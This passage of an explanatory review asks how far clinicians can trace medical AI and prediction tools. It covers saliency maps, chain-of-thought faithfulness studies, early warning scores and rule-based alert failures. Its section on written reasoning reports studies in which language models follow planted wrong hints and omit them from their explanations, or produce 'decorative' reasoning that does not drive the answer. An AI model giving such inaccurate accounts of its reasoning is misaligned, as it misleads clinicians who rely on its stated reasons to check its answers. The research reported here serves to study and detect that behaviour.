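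Either kind shows where the network found something, but not what it found. A bright patch over the edge of a lung may reflect the collapsed lung or the drain a doctor has already inserted to treat it.

A saliency map can also look convincing and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a test for this. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, which destroys what the network learned. A faithful map should then change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but guided backpropagation, a method known for its sharp outlines, kept producing nearly the same picture because it was largely tracing the edges in the photograph.

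In 2021 Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency-map methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They checked whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights, whether the maps stayed similar when they retrained the network, and how well the maps overlapped with regions that radiologists had marked. Every method failed at least one test. However, overlap with radiologists' marks tests a map's usefulness more than its faithfulness. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, a faithful map should highlight the drain and miss the region the radiologist marked.

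Binder and colleagues found problems with the randomisation test too. They showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score well on it, and that strong signals from the lower layers tend to survive when the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map need not change completely. Guided backpropagation remains a poor choice, but passing the test is only weak evidence for a method. Researchers can instead put a grey square over the area where the map is brightest and check whether the output drops. However, the square is unlike anything in the training images and may change the output for that reason alone.

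### Why written reasoning is not a log

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, but this doesn't solve these problems. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is a series of tokens produced this way before the final answer. Each token usually takes billions of multiplications, and none of them appear in the chain. If the chain contains the sentence "the low sodium suggests adrenal failure", this shows that the sentence was a probable continuation of the text, but not how much the sodium affected the diagnosis.

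Unlike a SHAP chart, the chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model takes it as input when producing the answer. But the model also takes the question as input, so information can reach the answer either through the chain or directly from the question. If the direct route dominates, the chain may read like the derivation of an answer the model would have given anyway. MYCIN had no such direct route, because it reached its conclusions through the rules it printed.

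Researchers can't tell from the text alone which route mattered, so they have to intervene. They can alter the question or the chain, or plant a clue and check whether it appears in the stated reasons. *Position* (2026), which proposes training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes another option, which is to change the factors cited as decisive in the chain and check whether the answer changes as the chain implied.

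A chain may also mislead because nobody supplied a relevant fact. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to continue the text they are given, and that continuing a text does not register what is missing from it. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the patient's history shrank from complete to 20% of the information, the proportion of cases in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not widen. Several members of the team work for a company, Atman Labs. Their subject is triage without a clinician, so the figures may not apply to a tool that assists a doctor. But where MYCIN would have prompted the doctor for a missing fact, a language model may continue without it. A clinician who checks every sentence against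 the record may then find no mistake, because the mistake was the failure to ask for that fact.

### Tests on medical questions

In the largest medical test so far, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues ran 14 language models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions, using 200 from each. They changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or sex, whether a symptom was present, or whether a condition was mild or severe. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed.

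In one case the original question asked for a drug to prevent acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the chain still discussed acute mountain sickness and the answer stayed the same. The averages for the 11 models with stored chains were similar:

| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
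| Chain mentioned the new detail | 2.9% | about 8% |
| Chain did not mention it | about 17% | 72.9% |

An unchanged answer was usually not an error. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and for 98.5% of them agreed that the original answer was still defensible or at least not clearly wrong. The evidence against the chains is that they rarely mentioned the change. To check whether their word-matching had missed paraphrases, Xu and colleagues had a language model judge the meaning, and the figure rose from 72.9% to 74.3%. Neither method can detect a change that the model took into account without mentioning it. Some of the details may also have been irrelevant to the question, in which case a concise doctor wouldn't have mentioned them either.

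Two further experiments don't depend on what the chain mentions. Xu and colleagues damaged the chains by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, then let the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points. The models still had the question and could have solved it afresh, and average accuracy can stay the same when some answers become right and others become wrong. But the nine standard open models also did about as well when they answered without a chain, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points in favour of answering directly. Together, these results make it unlikely that the models relied heavily on the chains to reach their answers.

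Xu and colleagues call such chains "decorative", meaning that they don't cause the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, which would mean that they misdescribe what did cause it. A decorative chain may contain accurate medical information and help a doctor check the answer, as a textbook would.

Their numbers also apply to a limited group of models. The 11 open ones are small, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two of them produced chains of only about 21 words. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, did better, with 51% of cases in the bottom right cell of the table. HuatuoGPT-o1, which was trained to reason this way on medical problems, reached 80%. The researchers had stored only the answers from the three commercial models, so they could not measure what those models' chains mentioned.

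Afolabi and colleagues tested more capable commercial models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and support each one with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Removing a step's quotation changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

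This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because exam questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. A doctor who used all three clues would still recognise the disease (Chediak-Higashi syndrome) with one blacked out. Afolabi and colleagues also found that blacking out a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and took this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only eight questions, the ones it got wrong out of 100. For Claude and Gemini, the difference could be due to chance.

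A test with planted hints gives clearer results, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint but followed it about as often as the others. The test used blunt hints and a fairly simple search for mentions of them. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could plausibly act as such a hint, and a doctor reading the model's reasons might see only symptoms that fit that diagnosis.

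Not every cue had this effect. When Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models did not start to prefer B. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, lost 38.8 percentage points of accuracy when they shuffled the options. The studies differ too much in design to show that newer models no longer have this problem, but they do show that we shouldn't generalize from one model and one cue to all models and cues.

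Earlier tests also found that models used hints without disclosing them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in 2025 that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Their questions were mostly non-medical. Ji and colleagues built a medical benchmark the same year with seven kinds of hint. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model tested on it combined good performance with safe behaviour.

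If a researcher edits the reasoning chain of a model that reads medical images as well as text, and the answer follows the edit, the model may be deferring to whatever text it receives. The result therefore doesn't establish that the chain controls the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) identifies this deference as a confound that earlier tests did not control for.

### Conditions, rules and citations

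Instead of relying on a model's chain of reasoning, developers can put some steps in a form that a person can check separately, such as written rules. *From engineering principles to healthcare practice* (Domingues, 2026) describes a prototype in which learned models make predictions and guideline rules act as a guardrail. In tests on cancer and intensive care data, contraindicated recommendations fell from 18% to 6%. The paper reports this as a 78% reduction in guideline violations, although a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction. When a rule blocks a drug, a doctor can read the rule and the finding that triggered it. The rules don't make the model's prediction easier to trace, and they can stop only the mistakes that someone has written a rule about.

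A language model can also extract findings from a doctor's notes and pass them to ordinary software that applies a protocol such as the early warning score. Everything after the extraction is then as traceable as the paper version, so a clinician only has to check that the extracted findings match the notes. The risk again comes from what the notes leave out. If they don't mention steroids and the model records "no steroids", the program will make the same leap as MYCIN's Rule 395, but there will be no question 23 to show where the answer came from.

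Other systems search a library of guidelines, insert the most relevant passages into the model's input and have it cite them. A reader can open a citation and check whether the passage exists, supports the claim and applies to the patient. But the citation can't show that the passage determined the recommendation, since the model may have produced the recommendation first and attached a suitable source.

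In September 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues described MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a system for lung cancer decisions, in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. The system lists several treatments with the conditions for each, the facts still missing and a fallback. Some of the Chinese group work for Medlinker, a technology company in Beijing.

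In one example, a 68-year-old patient's cancer had probably returned after surgery. The patient also had scarring lung disease, needed continuous oxygen and spent most of the day in a bed or chair. Radiation might control the tumour but could irreversibly damage the remaining lung. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, kept a more intensive local treatment as a conditional option, and listed low-dose palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. It also listed what doctors had to find out, including whether a biopsy confirmed the cancer and whether the lung disease was active. Local treatment could go ahead if the answers were favourable. If they were unfavourable, the doctors were to switch to the fallback, and if they remained unclear, to stay with the cautious option and reassess.

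An oncologist can dispute any of these conditions without knowing how the model works, which is hard to do with a bare recommendation. However, the conditions are generated text. A panel of 20 senior physicians wrote acceptable strategies for 40 cases, but the researchers used them only to score the system's output. The example also comes from a single run, so it can't show whether the same patient would get the same conditions if the system ran again.

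| Step | Can a clinician check it? |
|---|---|
| Extracting findings from the notes | Yes, by comparing them with the notes |
| Applying a written rule in ordinary software | Yes, by repeating it |
| Stating a condition for a treatment | Its medical sense, but not whether the model used it |
| Citing a guideline passage | Its existence, content and relevance, but not its influence on the answer |
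| Choosing which treatments and passages to include | Only with independent knowledge of the alternatives |
| Ranking the treatments | The stated reasons, but not the calculation |

Wang and colleagues tested the system with 250 physicians from 98 institutions, who wrote 2,250 treatment plans for the 40 cases. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how fully a plan met the panel's requirements. Physicians averaged 53 without help, 61 with a search tool that used the same library, and 66 with the system. The five-point gain over the search tool suggests that the conditional format, or something else the system adds to a search, helped physicians write more complete plans. The physicians treated no patients in the study, and a more complete plan is not necessarily a better choice of treatment.

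The largest gains were in the alternative treatments and the conditions for switching between them. When the system filled in the physicians' answer form by itself, it scored 19 points higher than the physicians who used the system. The physicians evidently left out much of what the panel wanted. The researchers could count these omissions because the panel had listed its requirements for each case in advance. A doctor with a new patient has no such list, and if the system leaves out a treatment, the doctor sees nothing on the screen to question.

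## Do simple rules predict less accurately than learned models?

Hospitals would have little reason to accept an opaque model if a readable one predicted just as well. Early warning scores are a good test of whether readable models do, because points tables and learned models are both designed to predict which ward patients will soon need intensive care or die.

### Six scores on the same patients

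*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted whether a patient would die on the ward or move from there to intensive care within the next 24 hours. The study covered 362,926 adult hospital stays on medical and surgical wards at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, in the northeastern United States, between March 2019 and November 2023. One of these events occurred in 16,693 stays (4.6%).

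Three of the scores use points that a nurse can add up by hand: the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), its 2017 revision (NEWS2) and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three are commercial products that Edelson and colleagues class as artificial intelligence. They are the Rothman Index, eCART (a set of boosted trees) and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the record system of Epic, a large American supplier.

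Each score has its own scale, so the researchers matched thresholds on the other scores to the two NEWS thresholds that call for action. They matched a NEWS of 5 to the threshold on each other score with the closest sensitivity, and a NEWS of 7 to the one with the closest specificity.

| Score | AUROC | Alerts correct, matched to NEWS 5 | Alerts correct, matched to NEWS 7 | Median warning, matched to NEWS 5 | Median warning, matched to NEWS 7 |
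|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 28 hours | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 20 hours | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 31 hours | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 26 hours | 5 hours |

eCART came first by a wide margin. At the higher threshold it would have flagged 4,809 fewer patients than NEWS and still picked up 1,473 more of the deteriorations. At the lower threshold it would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients and missed only 66 more deteriorations.

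NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals. Its advantage over the Rothman Index is less clear. Their overall AUROCs were nearly the same, and the Rothman Index had a slightly higher one at three hospitals, but a larger share of NEWS alerts was correct at both thresholds.

Edelson and colleagues recorded a warning time of zero hours for every deterioration that a score missed, which makes the Rothman and Epic products look worse than if they had counted only the patients each score flagged. At the higher threshold, the Rothman Index flagged fewer than half (47.5%) of the patients who deteriorated, so its median warning time had to be zero however early those warnings came.

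The comparison was also slightly uneven. The Epic and Rothman scores were in use at the hospitals during the study, and rapid response nurses at four of the seven received alerts on their phones. The study counted an alert as false if it led to treatment that prevented a deterioration, and as correct if it prompted a transfer to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards from the records, so those scores could not affect anyone's care. They found similar results at hospitals with and without phone alerts, which makes a large distortion less likely.

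Two of the researchers also had a financial interest in eCART, which performed best. Edelson owns shares in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and she and Churpek have a patent on the score that pays royalties. They also had a financial interest in the Epic index doing poorly, because it competes with eCART.

Other studies disagree about whether NEWS or the Epic index is more accurate. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies at American universities, and the Epic index appeared to do better in two of them. One of those two counted calls to a rapid response team as deteriorations. Doctors who could see the Epic score may have made some of those calls because of it, which would make the score look more accurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives an average AUROC of 0.79 for the Epic index over 542,983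 hospital stays, close to the Yale figure. But that average includes the Yale data, and the results varied a great deal between hospitals.

The ranking of scores can also depend on the measure. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five scores in 50,645 Italian patients. NEWS had the highest AUROC, but the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score was better calibrated, and a larger share of its alerts were correct.

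### Better inputs or a more complex model?

The scores in the Yale results are hard to sort into readable and opaque ones because the Epic index has features of both. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the index is an ordinal logistic regression, a version of logistic regression for outcomes in ordered categories, which makes it closer in form to NEWS than to eCART. It is hard to examine mainly because Epic has not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed and validated the index.

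eCART differs from the others in its inputs as well as its form. It uses the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores includes either. Edelson and colleagues suggest that trends of this kind prevent false alarms about patients whose readings are abnormal but stable, such as people with a long-standing irregular heartbeat. They also credit the boosted trees, which can handle missing values and interactions between inputs. Only the second explanation has anything to do with readability. A committee could add a row for the highest breathing rate of the past day to a points table, and a nurse could still add up the total.

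The current version, eCARTv5, has 97 inputs. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) fitted the model to 901,491 admissions in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in other states. In the prospective part of the test, software calculated the score in real time for 205,946 new admissions. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.767 for NEWS and 0.768 for eCARTv2, a logistic regression the same group developed in 2014.

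The difference of 0.06 between the two versions of eCART may not be due to replacing the regression alone. The new version also has trends and more recent data, and Churpek and colleagues name all three changes as possible reasons for the improvement. In the largest health system of the retrospective test, with 930,008 admissions, the regression scored slightly higher than eCARTv5 (0.812 to 0.807). In the prospective test at the same health system, eCARTv5 scored higher (0.817 to 0.774).

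In 2016, Churpek and other members of the group had run a fairer test of the model's form by giving several methods the same inputs from 269,999 admissions. A logistic regression with one weight per measurement had an AUROC of 0.74, a regression with a curve for each measurement had 0.77, and a random forest had 0.80. The curves, which a person can read as in a generalized additive model, closed about half the gap between the simplest regression and the forest. The other half is a fair estimate of how much less accurate a readable model was than the forest on those data.

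The prospective test of eCARTv5 is stronger evidence than the Yale comparison because the software had to work with records as they came in, including late and mistaken entries. This lowered its accuracy slightly, with an AUROC of 0.817 for live scores in a subset of admissions, compared with 0.825 when the researchers recalculated the scores later from the records. The researchers calculated NEWS and eCARTv2 only afterwards, which if anything favoured these older scores. However, eCARTv5 underestimated the risk of the patients with the highest scores. The test also does not independently confirm the Yale result. Edelson and Churpek worked on both studies, and the hospitals probably overlap, since some were in Connecticut and Yale's ethics board approved the study.

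### Is there a necessary trade-off?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop RiskSLIM, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful. A table of ages, pulse rates and blood tests is data of this kind.

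Rudin argues that many different models usually fit a finite set of patient records about equally well. If that group of models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that a person can read. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that a computer can find it in reasonable time. Rudin also argues that developers who can read a model notice mistakes in its data and correct them, which may improve accuracy over several rounds of work.

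The best-known evidence from medicine is a review by Christodoulou and colleagues, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (2019), which covers 282 comparisons from 71 studies. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. It performed better in the other 137, by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Bias can arise, for example, when researchers tune the new method on the same patients they later test it on, which makes the method look better than it is.

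The review supports a narrower conclusion than its title. Flexible methods need a lot of data to find interactions that a regression would miss, and half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, while the eCART group had hundreds of thousands of admissions. Christodoulou and colleagues also counted single decision trees as machine learning, although these are easy to read and often predict poorly. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on a heart-monitoring model, summarises a separate review in which Linnen and colleagues compared statistical models with points scores for predicting deterioration. Across six studies, the average AUROC was 0.80 for the models and 0.73 for the points scores. But the statistical models included logistic regression, so the difference shows an advantage of fitting weights to data, not necessarily of using opaque models.

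The evidence on ward deterioration weakens Rudin's claim but does not refute it. A learned model with more inputs clearly did better than the points tables, and in the 2016 comparison a forest did better than regressions with the same inputs. Neither eCART paper included a readable model with eCARTv5's trends, so it is unknown whether one would come close to eCARTv5.

### Images, waveforms and free text

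Rudin's condition that inputs be meaningful fails for raw images, since a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. She has not given up on interpretable image models, and has worked on networks that show similar parts of training images as the reasons for a classification. But people can read only the last steps of such a network, because the layers that determine which parts are similar remain opaque.

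Waveforms, such as the continuous heart tracing from a bedside monitor, raise a similar difficulty. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, point out that these signals contain more information than the occasional readings in the record, including small variations between heartbeats that may be early signs of organ failure. A person or a program has to turn the signal into findings before a points score can use it. For the seizure score 2HELPS2B, neurologists interpret the EEG by eye, so the score depends on their skill even though its card is readable.

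Free text is a mixed case, as a comparison of sepsis detectors in a Spanish hospital shows. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues, 2026) used 218,715 episodes from 2014 to 2018. Experts at the hospital had confirmed each case of sepsis at the time, so the researchers did not need billing codes to identify cases. The best rule-based method, which combined two standard checklists, had an AUROC of 0.90. A random forest reached 0.94, and combining its output with one of the checklists raised this to 0.95. The combined model and the rules both detected 93% of sepsis cases, but specificity was 84% for the model and 73% for the rules.

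Of the forest's 230 inputs, 168 came from doctors' and nurses' notes. Many of these recorded whether a note mentioned a particular symptom or body part, yes or no. A person can understand such an input, and a points table could include a few of them, but the forest had the advantage of using all 168 at once. A language model that reads the whole note would differ from both because it doesn't reduce the text to a list that a person can inspect.

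Several features of the study could exaggerate the difference. For patients with sepsis, the model used data from the 48 hours before the experts' diagnosis, and the notes from that time may already mention a suspected infection. For everyone else, it used data from the first 48 hours in hospital. The researchers developed and tested the model at one hospital, using only past records, and some of the paper's authors work for the institute that built it. However, the design favoured the rules in one respect, because the experts' definition of sepsis was a modified version of one of the checklists.

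Borges-Sa and colleagues report that the model cut false positives by 39.6%, from 21.7% to 13.1% of all episodes. The percentages in their results imply that about 20% of the test episodes had sepsis, although the paper gives the figure as 5.4%. If 20% of episodes had sepsis, about 59% of the model's alerts would be correct. At 5.4%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 25% would be, compared with 16% for the rules.

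### How many alerts are false?

The same arithmetic applies to any warning system. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate and a tool has a sensitivity of 80%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Deteriorations missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alerts | 95 | 47.5 |
| Share of alerts correct | 30% | 46% |

Among the 950 patients who won't deteriorate, raising specificity from 90% to 95% halves the number of false alerts, from 95 to about 48. Raising sensitivity by five points would add only two or three correct alerts. A tool with a reported sensitivity and specificity of 90% may therefore still produce more false alerts than correct ones.

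Real alerts on a ward are less often correct than this, because the software recalculates the score many times during a stay and most readings come from quiet periods. Based on Edelson and colleagues' percentages, only about 1.1% of the sampled readings came within 24 hours before a deterioration. In 1,000 readings, a NEWS of 5 or more would produce about 60 alerts, 6 of them correct. To get 6 correct alerts, eCART would need 33 and the Epic index would need 89. NEWS and eCART differ by only 2.7 percentage points in specificity at these thresholds (94.5% and 97.2%), but a nurse using eCART would answer half as many false alarms. With less alert fatigue, clinicians may also be more likely to act on the 6 correct alerts.

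A correct alert may not be useful, because staff may already know that the patient is deteriorating. Edelson and colleagues could not tell how often this was true of the patients flagged by each score. For example, an alert counts as correct even if a doctor has just ordered the patient's transfer to intensive care. A false alert may still be useful if it brings a nurse to a patient who needs help but not intensive care.

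### Do patients benefit?

A prediction can help a patient only if someone responds to it and an effective treatment exists. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) examined this for the Epic index on four general wards at Stanford. When a patient's score crossed a threshold (65, according to Edelson and colleagues), the software alerted the nurse and doctor, who then followed an agreed procedure.

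The researchers used a regression discontinuity design. Patients who score just under a threshold are much like those who score just over it, but only those over it set off the alert. If the rate of bad outcomes drops suddenly at the threshold, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause. The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients. The combined rate of rapid response team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than expected from the trend below it.

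The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large. The estimate applies to patients near the threshold, and the effect may differ for the sickest. A nurse and doctor who have already met about a patient because of the alert may not need to call the rapid response team, and the missing call would count as an improvement in the combined outcome even if the patient was no better off. Few patients may reach such a high score in time. In the Yale data, a threshold of 65 would have flagged only 30% of the deteriorations.

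A larger study of the Epic index in 2026, by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues, measured deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, where the software sent alerts directly to rapid response teams. Deaths fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards, according to *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, an announcement by Rutgers Health, part of the university involved. The odds of death fell by about 24% before adjustment and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, so patients in the later period were evidently somewhat less ill. Other changes in care between the two periods may explain part of the remaining reduction.

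Rapid response teams also saw these patients more often, in 37.5% of stays compared with 25.3%. The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff training, and one of them attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. The Epic index ranked fifth of six for accuracy at Yale. If these results hold up, a hospital that uses a mediocre score but organises its response well could do more for its patients than one with a better score that nobody acts on.

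Randomized trials rule out most of these alternative explanations, but few exist. The most striking result comes from CONCERN, a learned model that predicts deterioration from nursing records. It uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, since a worried nurse checks more frequently, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. It shows the whole care team the risk as green, yellow or red. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN units, with a confidence interval from 22% to 47%, according to Liu's summary for doctors.

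This is a large effect for a warning system, and other trials would have to repeat it before hospitals could rely on it. The comparison with usual care also can't show whether the learned model was necessary. A simple count of extra nursing checks, displayed in the same three colours, might have achieved some of the benefit.

For sepsis, Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describe a randomized trial in an emergency department. With a learned alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% without it. But the review found inconsistent evidence on patient outcomes. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of earlier reviews, found that points scores, too, brought at best small and inconsistent reductions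 in deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the system's developer, VUNO, describe a planned trial. Groups of patients will move to the new system one after another, in random order.

None of these studies compared patients whose clinicians used a readable score with patients whose clinicians used an opaque one. Some of the models with encouraging results, including the Epic index, are regressions. Churpek and colleagues cite studies that linked two others, eCARTv2 and a model at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, to lower mortality. They add that eCARTv5, which predicts better than its predecessor, still needs a study of its effect on patients.

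## Does traceability help to find faults before they harm patients?

Developers and hospitals can look for faults by reading a system's rules or weights, by testing it on patients whose outcomes they know, or by monitoring it in use. Most of the evidence about which methods work comes from investigations of individual systems. Four of the best documented involve different faults: a misleading pattern in the training data, rules that broke after changes to other software, poor accuracy at a new hospital, and a model that predicted the wrong thing.

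### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project still decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

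Another program in the project learned if-then rules from the data, and one of its rules predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the researchers asked thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that used this pattern to decide who could go home might have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

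The researchers were fairly sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew of ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and therefore appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose the logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

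About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model, which has a readable curve for each input, to records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these two histories also received earlier and more aggressive care. The project's researchers had not noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. Reading the learned rules had revealed one problem in the data, but the neural networks may have learned others that the rules did not contain.

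The curves also showed a problem in how staff had recorded the data. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was zero, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A neural network trained on these records would still return a risk for a patient with a pulse of 80, and its output would not show that the training data contained no such value.

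Testing the networks on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the asthma problem. The asthma patients in those records had received intensive treatment, so a prediction that they would survive was usually correct. Caruana notes that such a prediction could help an insurer estimate its costs. The prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment. A randomized trial could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after asthma patients had died at home.

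The case is strong evidence for readable models, but it depended on the doctors already knowing that asthma was dangerous. They could not have recognised a misleading curve for a blood test if nobody understood how the test related to pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues, for example, found a small jump in risk at age 67 and could only suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity or health insurance.

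Editing the model also involves some guesswork. A researcher can remove the asthma term or make it raise the risk, but can't tell from the records how large the increase should be, since they contain few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data does not solve the problem either. The model could presumably recover much of the pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing.

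### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Rules that people can read may still fail for years. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had developed its own outpatient record system.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often causes thyroid problems. One alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested within the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients would not have triggered the alert for a year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly, as patients with the new code replaced those with the old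 one. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the alert when it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One graph immediately looked wrong because an alert about testing two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert could not fire until somebody removed them. Staff were supposed to record every rule change by hand, but nobody had recorded either of these. The automatic log was also faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

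The other two failures produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record contained reminders to order a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. In the other case, after a server restarted, an external service stopped recognising any drug as an antiplatelet, a drug such as aspirin that helps prevent blood clots. The hospital's software then recommended antiplatelets for patients with coronary artery disease who were already taking them.

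| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | New drug code | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | Accidental conditions | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | From a graph, after it had ended |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | About 3 days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users reported it immediately |
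| Antiplatelet drugs | Drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

Wright and colleagues estimated these effects by using linear regression to predict how many alerts a working rule would have produced on the same dates. The number of patients affected was much smaller, because the software can repeat an alert every time somebody opens a patient's record.

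Clinicians quickly reported the extra alerts, but the missing ones went unnoticed for years. A doctor who receives a recommendation to start aspirin can see that aspirin is already on the patient's medication list. When an alert fails to appear, the doctor has no recommendation or trace to check. To notice the fault, the doctor would have to remember that the patient was due a test, and hospitals install reminders because doctors sometimes forget.

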